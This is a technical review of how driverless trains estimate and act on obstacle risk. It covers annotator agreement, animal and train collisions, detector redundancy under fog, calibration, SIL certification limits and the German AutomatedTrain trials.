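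Engineers could give a train some of this knowledge. Timetables, maps of footpaths and records of past trespassing would change the starting probability that a person is at a given place. Other knowledge is harder to collect, such as the season when people leave the paths to gather mushrooms, an example from Müller and Schmidt.

### Training on people's ratings

If rules can't capture how people judge risk, a neural network might learn it from images that people have labelled with a level of risk. In *SMART-RD*, Bescop, Goeman and colleagues (2024) produced the first such labels for railways, using 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. Three annotators rated the overall risk in each image as secure, moderate or high. They also scored the risk from 0 to 10 for weather, light, users (people, animals and other moving things) and context, such as an unguarded crossing or a curve.

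The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing conclusions. The last column shows how often the better of two neural networks told risky images from safe ones.

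| Label | Agreement (α) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.59 | 78% |
| Weather | 0.72 | 76% |
| Light | 0.74 | 75% |
| Users | 0.78 | 81% |
| Context | 0.68 | 76% |

Overall risk would be the most useful label for a decision layer, but it is the only one for which agreement between annotators is below the usual threshold. Its alpha of 0.59 means that the annotators still disagreed 41% as much as they would have by chance. Where they disagree, a network learns whichever rating the researchers' method of combining the ratings produces. The network's accuracy then measures how well it reproduces that rating, not whether the rating is right.

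The three annotators disagreed about people on platforms. One saw no serious danger in a pedestrian waiting there, while the other two tended to give a high score once the train was at a certain distance. Bescop and colleagues got their best overall results by training on the median of the three scores, which for these pedestrians follows the two more cautious annotators. However, the drivers in Müller and Schmidt's study rated its platform scene the least dangerous of all. A train that learned from the median scores might therefore brake for passengers whom professional drivers would ignore.

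The high agreement on users may hide this problem. Many images show an empty track or someone in an obvious position, and agreement about those can raise the alpha for the whole set even if the annotators disagreed about the ambiguous people, whom a train most needs help assessing.

The classifier had similar trouble. When the researchers left out borderline images, those with low but non-zero scores, accuracy rose from 71% to 86% for weather and from 77% to 89% for context. For users, meaning the risk from people, it stayed at about 81%, although that figure varied by several points between test runs.

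An accuracy of 78% is also less useful than it sounds, because the test set contained equal numbers of risky and safe images. Suppose that only one image in 100 on a real line is risky and that the network classifies 78% of each kind correctly. In 10,000 images, it would give 78 correct warnings and 2,178 false ones. As a first baseline, the result shows that the images contain some information about risk, but the network is far from ready to control a brake.

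It might be better to train on the narrower labels and calculate overall risk separately, so that engineers could correct the treatment of platforms without relabelling the images. The annotators' scores suggest how to combine the narrower labels. Overall risk rose with the scores for users and context but was only weakly related to weather and light, which mattered mainly when they were bad. Bescop and colleagues describe weather and light as making an existing danger worse, which is a reason to multiply such factors instead of adding points for them, as the 2025 train model does.

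### Animals

The severity of hitting an animal depends mostly on its size. Rosić separates large animals, which can endanger the train, from small and medium-sized ones, which usually can't. Rosić groups people with the smaller animals because a collision may kill them but doesn't threaten the train. For this group, Rosić recommends sounding the horn, slowing down and, if necessary, braking, but not using the emergency brake, which, according to the thesis, can itself cause a derailment. The European use cases, however, would allow emergency braking for a person. A severity estimate therefore needs to specify whether it measures harm to the train or to whoever is hit, because otherwise two systems could produce the same estimate for a collision and still react differently.

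Classifying animals by size alone doesn't work well for herds. By Rosić's categories, five sheep are five medium-sized animals, none of which endangers the train. But a train that strikes several at once hits a much larger mass, which the categories don't cover. The movements of herd animals are also linked, so a system can't treat them as independent risks. If each of five sheep has a 10% chance of stepping onto the track and they move independently, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If they always move together, the chance is 10%, but all five would be on the track.

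It is also unclear how animals respond to the horn. Rosić reports that some European countries require drivers to sound it when they see animals on or near the track, while others forbid this because the animal may freeze on the rails. Both rules may be right for different species or distances, but neither is a measurement of how animals behave. Until someone measures the response, a system can't determine whether sounding the horn raises or lowers the probability of hitting a cow.

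The basic figures are also poor. To estimate how often an animal gets out of the way, engineers need to count near misses as well as collisions. According to Rosić, no European country includes near misses with large animals in its safety reports. Denmark's reports are the most detailed in the EU, but they group minor collisions with animals, fallen trees and small objects together, so Rosić had to assume that about half involved larger animals.

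To fill this gap, Rosić surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers, who remembered 18 collisions with large animals and 37 near misses. On those numbers, about a third of dangerous encounters end in a collision. The true share is probably lower, because drivers are more likely to forget a near miss than a collision.

Fences don't remove the need for estimates about animals. Britain has fenced its railways since the mid-nineteenth century, yet Rosić notes that Europe's deadliest collision between a train and animals happened there.

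### Other trains and virtual coupling

A train is much easier to predict than a person or a cow. It can't steer off the rails, it usually follows a timetable, and the signalling system supplies its position and keeps other trains a full braking distance away. Rosić puts collisions at about 0.6% of railway accidents in the EU, but a collision between two passenger trains in Belgium killed 19 people.

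*Virtual coupling* would remove most of that distance. Trains would run close together without a physical coupling, exchanging their positions and speeds by radio. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Risk Assessment Methodologies of Decision-making for Virtually Coupled Trains* that traditional protection can't work at such short distances, so the following train has to assess the risk itself.

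The required gap then depends heavily on how hard the leading train can brake. The table assumes that both trains are travelling at 160 km/h and that the following train starts braking one second after the leader, at 0.7 m/s².

| Leading train | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 0.7 m/s² | 44 m |
| Brakes at 0.8 m/s² | 221 m |
| Brakes at 1.2 m/s² | 632 m |
| Stops instantly | 1,455 m |

An error of 0.1 m/s² in the leader's braking rate changes the gap by 176 m. The case in the last row is nearly impossible in normal braking, but a train that runs into a landslide may stop in far less than its braking distance. Designers of virtual coupling have to decide whether such a stop is rare enough to accept, because guarding against it would mean keeping trains a full braking distance apart again.

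Wu and colleagues describe several ways of measuring the risk. The simplest is the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It works badly here. Two trains 50 m apart and travelling at the same speed have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. But if the leader brakes at 0.8 m/s² and the follower brakes a second later at 0.7 m/s², they collide after about 25 seconds. The measure also needs extra information near stations, where two trains may be approaching the same set of points on different tracks.

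In that example, the trains collide at a relative speed of only about 12 km/h, because their speeds have had little time to diverge. A shorter gap can therefore make a collision more likely but less severe.

Probabilistic measures represent the leader's position as a range of possible values. One of them, *conditional value at risk*, is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. If a gap between trains carries a 1% chance of a collision with a loss of 1,000, and no loss otherwise, the average loss is 10 over all cases, 200 over the worst 5% and 1,000 over the worst 1%. By choosing the share, designers can set the train's caution anywhere between the average and the worst case.

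Wu and colleagues conclude that probabilistic methods deal with uncertain inputs better than fixed thresholds do. Their conclusion is about what the methods can represent, and the inputs may still be inaccurate. Measurements are also scarcest for the worst 1% of stops, since 1,000 recorded stops include only ten of them. Trains have a great advantage over other obstacles because they can measure their own brakes and send the result to the train behind.

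### Missed detections

All these estimates require the system to detect the obstacle first. Human drivers sometimes fail at this too. Rosić examined 216 cases of stationary obstacles on railway tracks in Serbia from 2010 to 2019. Drivers responded inadequately in 12 of them, or about 6%. In 11 of the 12, the driver noticed the obstacle too late, mainly because of a distraction, and in the other the driver misjudged the risk. Attention therefore seems to matter more than judgement for stationary objects. The figures don't cover people on the track, where the risk is harder to judge.

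Drivers and machines are difficult to compare directly. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes several possible measures. The distance at which a driver detects an obstacle is meaningless if the obstacle appears suddenly. The time left before the train reaches the obstacle depends strongly on the train's speed. Measuring reaction time requires knowing when the obstacle first appeared, which is hard to determine.

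*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates how often a detector for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h would miss an obstacle. The detector has three modules, each with two channels that have their own cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

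The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could make one module miss an obstacle.
2. Test each channel for kinds of obstacle that it systematically fails to recognise.
3. Test whether the two channels in a module make their errors independently.
4. Calculate how often a whole module misses an obstacle.
5. Combine three modules and calculate how often all of them miss it.

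For step 2, the researchers divide the images that a channel recognises as obstacles into classes. They then draw random images from a large collection of obstacles until every class has turned up, and keep drawing to see whether any obstacle fits none of them. Rare classes determine how many draws are needed, since a class that makes up 1 in 10,000 images takes 10,000 draws on average to appear. The test can't show that the channel misses a kind of obstacle, such as crouched people, if the collection contains no images of it.

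In their example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. The rest is multiplication:

- One module misses an obstacle: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Rate per hour: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one miss in three billion hours, while the limit they use is one in ten million. A single module would miss an obstacle about once in 7,500 hours, which is far too often. (The paper prints a rate about half as high for one module, but this doesn't follow from its own inputs and doesn't affect the final result.)

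The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. Even if each of the six were a poor detector that missed 10% of obstacles, the same calculation would still give about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just inside the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test whether two channels fail independently by finding which pixels each relied on and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. But channels can use different pixels and still fail for the same reason. One might detect heads and the other legs, and both could miss someone in dark clothes at dusk. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the failures are independent, both should miss about 16 in 10,000. All six channels should miss only about four in a billion, too few for any realistic test to confirm.

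### When fog affects every camera

The researchers accept that fog can affect both channels of a module at once. They expect the sensors to detect the problem, because thick fog produces a series of identical images without recognisable shapes. At least one channel should then report a fault. If it does, the train makes an emergency stop, and the fog causes a delay instead of a collision.

Thin fog is more dangerous because it may hide a person 80 m away while leaving the rails and the nearest mast clearly visible. The images still contain shapes, so the check does not detect a problem. Suppose that thin fog is present in 5% of encounters, that each channel misses half of all obstacles in thin fog and 1.6% in clear weather, and that the channels' errors are independent within each weather condition. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%.

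The chance that all six channels miss an obstacle in thin fog is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Only one encounter in 20 happens in such fog, but this still gives about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour. That is 650 times the limit and nearly 200,000 times the originally calculated rate, although each channel's average performance hasn't changed.

The limit is met only if all the channels fail together, with none reporting a fault, in no more than about one encounter in 830,000. Adding cameras wouldn't achieve this, because the same fog would affect them too. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which would help more because they work differently from cameras, and radar works well in fog. The train could also slow down when visibility drops, as in the on-sight use case, but only if it can recognise thin fog.

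### Whether a 5% risk means 5%

A probability estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the event happens. If a system gives each of 1,000 people a 5% chance of stepping onto the track, about 50 of them should do so. Few of the results so far test this. SMART-RD compares a network's output with people's opinions, and the 96.3% figure from the 2025 train simulation measures agreement between a risk level and the model's own formula. The ReSonAte experiment came closer by comparing estimated likelihoods with collisions, but it used a driving simulator for cars.

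Good estimates have to be calibrated, and they also have to be higher for people who step onto the track than for people who don't. If 1 in 10,000 people on platforms steps onto the track, a system that assigns that probability to everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't tell who is about to do so.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that even a simple success rate depends on the mix of test cases. In one example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog and 86% when the proportions are reversed. Both figures are correct, but they don't apply to a country with a different mix of animals.

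Wiesbrock's remedy is to model how often each condition occurs where the system will operate, and how conditions depend on each other, then draw test cases in those proportions. The report develops such a model for automatic train operation, including weather, track, signals and road crossings. Testers can also use the proportions to reweight existing results.

This would correct the average, but a train needs the rate for its current conditions. The channel in the fog example misses 4% of obstacles on a line where thin fog accompanies 5% of encounters, and would miss about 11% on a line where it accompanies 20%. In thin fog, it misses half of them on either line, and the train's speed in those conditions should be based on that rate. Engineers therefore need to measure the rate separately for each condition and run enough tests in the rare ones to do so.

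Estimates of whether a person will step in front of a train are hard to check, mainly because people rarely do. If a system assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000, engineers would have to observe 100,000 people given that estimate to expect ten to step out. Even then, any number from about 4 to 17 would be consistent with a correct estimate. The Dutch train's 49 runs could not have supplied nearly that many people. Hunter and colleagues found that railway workers tend to judge a line safe by its record, which is reasonable for an old line but doesn't help with a new system.

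The train's own actions also make it harder to check forecasts against what happened. If the train sounds its horn and a person steps back, nobody can tell whether that person would have stepped onto the track without the warning. Engineers could avoid part of this problem by running the system on trains with human drivers, recording its forecasts without letting it act, and comparing them with what people near the track do. The drivers would still sound their horns and brake, so engineers would have to record those actions and specify which action each forecast assumes.

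## Whether risk-based decisions can be certified and work in service

Before a driverless train can carry passengers, its makers have to convince an independent assessor that it is safe. As part of that test, European rail law limits how often each safety function may fail. Such limits suit brakes and signalling equipment but are harder to apply to a system that estimates whether someone will step onto the track.

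### Failure-rate limits

The EU's rail safety regulation gives engineers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. Foreste and colleagues found suitable codes for only a few of a driverless train's hazards, partly because the codes assume that someone is in the cab. They also found no similar system to compare the train with, so they estimated most of the risks explicitly.

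For that method, the regulation limits the *tolerable functional failure rate*, the number of failures per hour that a function is allowed to have. It sets the first two limits in the table, and Foreste and colleagues added the other two. The last column shows the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) that corresponds to each limit in their analysis.

| Possible result of a failure | Starting limit per hour | Level |
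|---|---|---|
| Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion hours) | SIL 4 |
| At least one death, few people affected | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million hours) | SIL 2 |
| Injuries but no deaths | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Possible minor injury | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |

SIL 3 covers limits from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷. A function falls in this range when, for example, other safeguards allow its limit to be relaxed from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

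Suppose a railway has 1,000 trains that each run for 5,000 hours a year. The fleet would have such a failure about once every two years at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and about once every 200 years at 10⁻⁹.

Nobody can confirm such rates by test runs alone. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in ten million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a hundred trains running day and night 34 years. A SIL therefore also determines how strictly engineers must design, review and test a function, which makes a high level expensive.

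### How other safeguards relax a limit

A failure doesn't always cause an accident. A train that stops at a platform without applying its holding brake will roll away only if the track slopes. Foreste and colleagues call conditions that prevent an accident, such as level track, physical barriers. They also count technical barriers, such as automatic train protection (ATP), and human ones, such as staff who check that a train is empty.

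Suppose a failure could kill one person, so the starting limit is 10⁻⁷. If an independent device would prevent the accident nine times out of ten, the function may fail ten times as often, so its limit becomes 10⁻⁶ and it needs SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. A second independent device, equally effective, would reduce the requirement to Basic Integrity.

The value of a technical barrier depends on how often it fails and how soon someone notices. Foreste and colleagues assume that staff or sensors test the horn every day. If a horn fails once in 10,000 hours, a daily test leaves a fault undiscovered for 12 hours on average, so the horn is out of order about 0.12% of the time. With a monthly test, it would be out of order about 3.6% of the time.

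The barriers must also be independent of the function they protect, which is difficult with obstacle detection. The analysts list prompt braking after an obstacle is detected as one way to avoid a collision if the horn fails. But the processing module commands both the horn and the braking based on the same detection, so if the cameras miss a person, it commands neither. The analysts left at least part of this barrier out of their calculation because conditions vary between routes.

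### Limits for the train's reactions

The next table gives the final limits, after allowing for barriers, for the functions most relevant to obstacles. The levels come from the analysts' conversion table.

| Function | Module | Final limit per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the evaluated reaction to an incident | Processing | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Define the reflexive reaction to an incident | Processing | None listed | – |
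| Command and supervise the horn | Processing | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Emulate the driver's actions | Processing | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Acquire data about the route ahead | Repository | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

Foreste and colleagues name reflexive reaction among the processing module's functions, but it appears in neither their list of hazards nor their list of final limits. The missing limit is a serious gap because a reflexive reaction, if the name means an immediate one, probably includes stopping for a person on the track.

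An assessor couldn't tell from these tables how often the train may fail to brake for a person. The limit for evaluated reactions doesn't clearly apply, because the only hazard the list connects with those reactions is a train that fails to sound a warning. The list connects a "wrong or missing" safe reaction with two other functions, the horn and the emulation of the driver, whose limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

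The strict limit for route data is easier to explain, because the system needs this data to identify the ego track, and the hazard list links wrong data to a late or missing reaction to danger.

None of these limits cover perception. Even a complete set would answer only part of the question, because a SIL measures how reliably a function does what its designers specified, not whether the specification is right. Engineers could build the 2025 train score to SIL 4, and it would still apply the gentler brake for a person at the closest distance.

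### The driving module

The designers of the European system wanted every function of the driving module to need only Basic Integrity. That would let railways use the same module on GoA2 trains, where the driver can intervene. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that Basic Integrity is safe without a driver. Seven of the 14 driving functions in their final list need a SIL.

| Driving function | Final limit per hour | Level |
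|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Determine the module's own state | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check the conditions for departure | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Compute speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The analysts suggest three ways to keep the driving module at Basic Integrity. Engineers could document existing barriers that the analysis missed, add new ones elsewhere on the train, or have the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. The last option would keep the driving module simple but add work to the processing module, which already handles obstacles and would become harder to certify.

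New barriers have weaknesses too. One proposal is to apply the emergency brake automatically when the service brake is too weak. The analysts don't know whether this would help if the brakes had overheated on a long descent, because the emergency brake might be weak for the same reason.

X2Rail-4's safety analysts had already raised concerns about the driving module, but they had little contact with the designers beyond giving them a list of hazards. The conflict was still unresolved in the December 2025 revision, in which Foreste and colleagues recommend a joint task force.

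### Accepting a risk without a failure

A risk-based system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours, a train correctly estimates a 1% chance of a fatal collision and keeps its speed because the chance is below its braking threshold. On average, it will have a fatal collision once every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a failure that could cause a death.

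Regulators would need to limit the risk that the system accepts deliberately, as well as how often it breaks down. A fixed rule to stop for every person on the track partly avoids deliberate risk, because its designers accept no collision that the brakes could prevent. But the detector that triggers the rule still has a threshold below which it doesn't classify a faint shape as a person.

Engineers also have to convert between failures per hour and failures per encounter. Thomas and Conrad report that the safe.trAIn project considers 1% an appropriate target for the chance that the perception system fails each time it has to detect something. If a train meets a person on the track once in 100,000 hours, this target gives 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that a train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. At that rate, the same detector would fail about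 once in 1,200 hours.

The choice of target therefore depends on how often obstacles occur, and Thomas and Conrad list this among the open questions. They report that published analyses differ. One analysis assigned levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3 to selected automated driving functions.

Another possibility is to require the system to be as good as a human driver. A simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours leads to fairly demanding targets. But Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 accident study which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. This would justify a much looser target, but many collisions are unavoidable because the train can't stop in time, and even a perfect detector with the same view and brakes couldn't prevent those. A fair comparison would count only the encounters where early detection could have made a difference.

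### Why learned components fit the rules badly

Rail software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If a train must stop for anything within half a metre of the rails, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with 0.5 m. A neural network that recognises people has no such line, because its behaviour comes from many parameters set during training, and no single one represents a crouched person. Thomas and Conrad call this a traceability problem, one of three problems they take from research on aircraft software.

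The second problem is test coverage. Engineers check that their tests of ordinary software have run every part of the code, because an untested branch may hide a fault. A neural network has few branches and performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so testing it on one random photograph may run almost all of its code. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that the network recognises people.

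The third is verification. A reviewer can check the reasoning in ordinary code by reading it, but can't do the same with a network's parameters. Testing with images can replace only part of that review.

Probabilistic models such as the train POMDP fit the rules somewhat better. A reviewer can trace the formula for updating a belief and check every line that implements it. But the model also depends on probabilities, such as the chance that a detector misses someone or that a bystander steps out. Reviewing the code can't show that these are right, and the evidence for them is thin. If the probabilities come from a neural network, the model also has the network's problems.

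### Proposed safety arguments

To get around these problems, Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operating conditions into very small sets, such as a person crouching on straight track at dusk in light rain. Engineers would specify the correct behaviour for each set, check that the training data include it, and test it separately. They could then use explanation methods to find which parts of the network contribute to that behaviour. This would restore some traceability, but a network's internal structure still has no accepted measure of coverage.

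The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Five levels of light, five kinds of weather, ten postures, four track layouts and five distances make 5,000 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. Doing this for every combination would take about 1.5 million images, many of them of rare scenes.

Even then, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only about Basic Integrity or a low SIL, so the surrounding system would have to provide the rest of the safety. They suggest combining different detectors, comparing results with maps, monitoring for unfamiliar images, and adding conventional checkers like those used for car trajectories. They also want engineers to write the safety case during development, so that its weak points can influence the design.

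Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how safe.trAIn built an example of such a case for a driverless regional train. They started from a list of 22 *AI safety concerns*, which are properties of machine learning that can make a system unsafe. The method works as follows:

1. Select the concerns that apply to the train and add any that are missing.
2. Break each one into specific goals, such as coping with fog.
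3. Set a requirement that engineers can check, if possible with a numerical threshold.
4. Collect evidence at the right stage of development, for example when preparing data or testing the trained model.
5. Have an independent assessor examine the complete case, then monitor the system in operation.

The third step relies on expert judgement. A team may be able to measure how much fog reduces detection but not know how large a reduction would make the whole train unsafe. Zeller and Schnitzer also note that lists of concerns are not claimed to be complete, so resolving every item doesn't prove that the train is safe.

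They found suitable methods for most of the concerns, including inaccurate labels and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. The project could not demonstrate solutions for four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Proof that results from artificial images apply to real ones |
| Corner cases | A way to find the rare situations and reliably detect unfamiliar ones |
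| Uncertainty | Work on this was outside the project |
| Data drift | Known monitoring methods, not yet applied to the train |

These gaps matter especially for risk-based decisions. Real images of corner cases, such as a crouched person at dusk, are scarce, so developers may need artificial ones. A risk estimate also needs a reliable measure of uncertainty, because a system that assigns a 99% probability to "rock" when the object is a person will treat the person as a rock. A fixed reaction depends less on the exact probability, but it can still fail if the detector misclassifies an object with high confidence.

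The project excluded the related concern that the meaning of the categories might change, on the grounds that people won't evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for the human body, but clothing and vehicles change. A detector trained before electric scooters became common might not recognise someone riding one over a level crossing. Monitoring for data drift would have to detect such changes.

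Road vehicles have more developed standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't distinguish a person in thin fog. Most errors in risk estimates are of the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how to construct a safety argument, but Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it doesn't set the safety requirements the AI must meet.

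### A driverless train in Germany

Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented the results of the AutomatedTrain project in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026. The German government funded the project with about €42 million. The partners equipped two trains with nearly identical sensors and computers but different software.

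Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook by the project partners, describes what each train did. The first, a Siemens Mireo, prepared itself for service, tested its own systems, drove from a siding to a platform and later returned to park, all at Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. The partners also arranged live demonstrations in Berlin-Spandau. The train ran at up to 40 km/h in a protected environment, on track with ETCS, with only a safety driver on board.

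The Mireo compared the objects it detected with a digital map to avoid mistaking fixed equipment for an obstacle. Its processing module could then sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. Neither the handbook nor Siemens' announcement, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, identifies the obstacles used in the tests or gives figures for detection distances, missed obstacles or false alarms.

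The second train, a Stuttgart S-Bahn unit, ran on public track with a detection system from Bosch. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that a qualified driver controlled the train because it isn't authorised to run without one. The detection system worked in *shadow mode*, meaning it observed the line but couldn't brake the train.

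Neither train tested the full sequence from detection to braking on a public line. The Mireo reacted to obstacles only on protected track. The S-Bahn train ran under ordinary railway conditions, but its system never had to act on what it detected.

The published evidence supports the feasibility of fully automated driving only for slow movements between depots and platforms. Marc Ludwig, who heads Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business, made the broader claim that the project shows it to be feasible in open rail systems. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a train stops from 40 km/h in about 88 m, but from 160 km/h it needs about 1.4 km, far beyond the range at which the Dutch system recognised people.

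The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the project's architecture and requirements. Its assessment covered the first five phases of the European rail development process, which come before detailed design, validation and acceptance, so it is not approval of a finished train.

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, mainly on closed track. Their record therefore supports automatic driving and the physical separation of people from trains, but it provides little evidence that a train can judge what someone beside an open line will do.

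Some projects keep a person involved instead. In the Dutch trial, staff at a centre in Utrecht could drive the train if the automation reached its limits, according to Europe's Rail. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Konsortium entwickelt sichere Fernsteuerung mit KI-basierter Hinderniserkennung für den Betrieb im Bahndepot* (2025) announces a project that builds on AutomatedTrain and safe.trAIn. Operators will move trains around depots by remote control, with support from AI obstacle detection. Remote control may be easier to certify because the operator makes the decisions, but it depends on the operator's attention and the radio link.

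### What a road safety record can show

Waymo already runs driverless cars on public roads, so cars can provide evidence from ordinary service, which the German trains can't yet do. One possible measure is their injury crashes per mile, compared with those of human drivers on similar roads.

A much lower crash rate over many miles would be strong evidence that the whole system injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads. The result would still depend on which human drivers count as comparable. Even a long road record is short by railway standards. A fleet that drives 200 million miles at an average of 20 mph accumulates 10 million hours, a third of the 30 million failure-free hours needed to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

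A crash rate doesn't show whether autonomous cars estimate risk accurately. A car that overestimated every danger could have few crashes because it would drive slowly and leave large gaps. Good sensors, a careful choice of routes and other drivers' reactions could also keep the rate low. Engineers would have to check separately whether the estimates are calibrated.

Injury statistics can miss serious failures too. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of motorway closed for construction and leaves it without hitting anything. The crash rate stays the same, but a regulator would have good reason to restrict such cars until the company finds the cause.

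The incident alone wouldn't show which part failed. The car may have missed the signs, relied on an outdated map, or detected the closure and still classified the road as passable. The last possibility would be a particular problem for a planner that relies on collision risk. A closed road may look safer than an open one because it is nearly empty, while the hazards that led to the closure, such as workers or missing pavement, may still be out of sight. In that case, a rule against entering closed roads would work better than a risk estimate based on visible obstacles.

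### Unnecessary stops

A driverless vehicle can avoid many collisions by stopping whenever its assessment of the situation is uncertain, but stopping also carries risks. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a typical safety goal for train perception, alongside detecting people and dangerous objects. Hard braking can injure standing passengers, and a long stop between stations may lead people to climb down onto the track. A car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, a risk that railway signalling largely prevents by keeping the following train at a distance.

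Where a train stops also matters. Under current European rules, a passenger alarm triggers the brakes after ten seconds unless the driver acknowledges it. Foreste and colleagues warn that a driverless train might have no radio contact with the control centre at that moment. Automatic braking could then leave a burning train in a tunnel. They propose that after a fire alarm, the train should continue to a station or rescue point. It can do so only if the driving module keeps working, which is another reason Basic Integrity may not be enough for that module.

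The AutomatedTrain partners' accounts don't include a rate of unnecessary stops, so this example uses invented figures to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a fleet makes 500 unnecessary emergency stops a year, and lowering its braking threshold would prevent one death every two years but raise unnecessary stops to 5,000 a year. If one stop in 10,000 seriously injures a passenger, the extra 4,500 stops cause about one serious injury every two years, and most people would probably accept the exchange. If one in 1,000 does, they cause nine serious injuries for every death prevented, and the choice is much harder.

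Before any train drives itself, railways could measure how often the system would stop it. In shadow mode, the system can record each time it would have braked, and reviewers can compare those moments with the camera images and the driver's actions. The Stuttgart train could supply such data for its own route. Estimating injuries would require separate records of what happens to passengers when existing trains brake hard.
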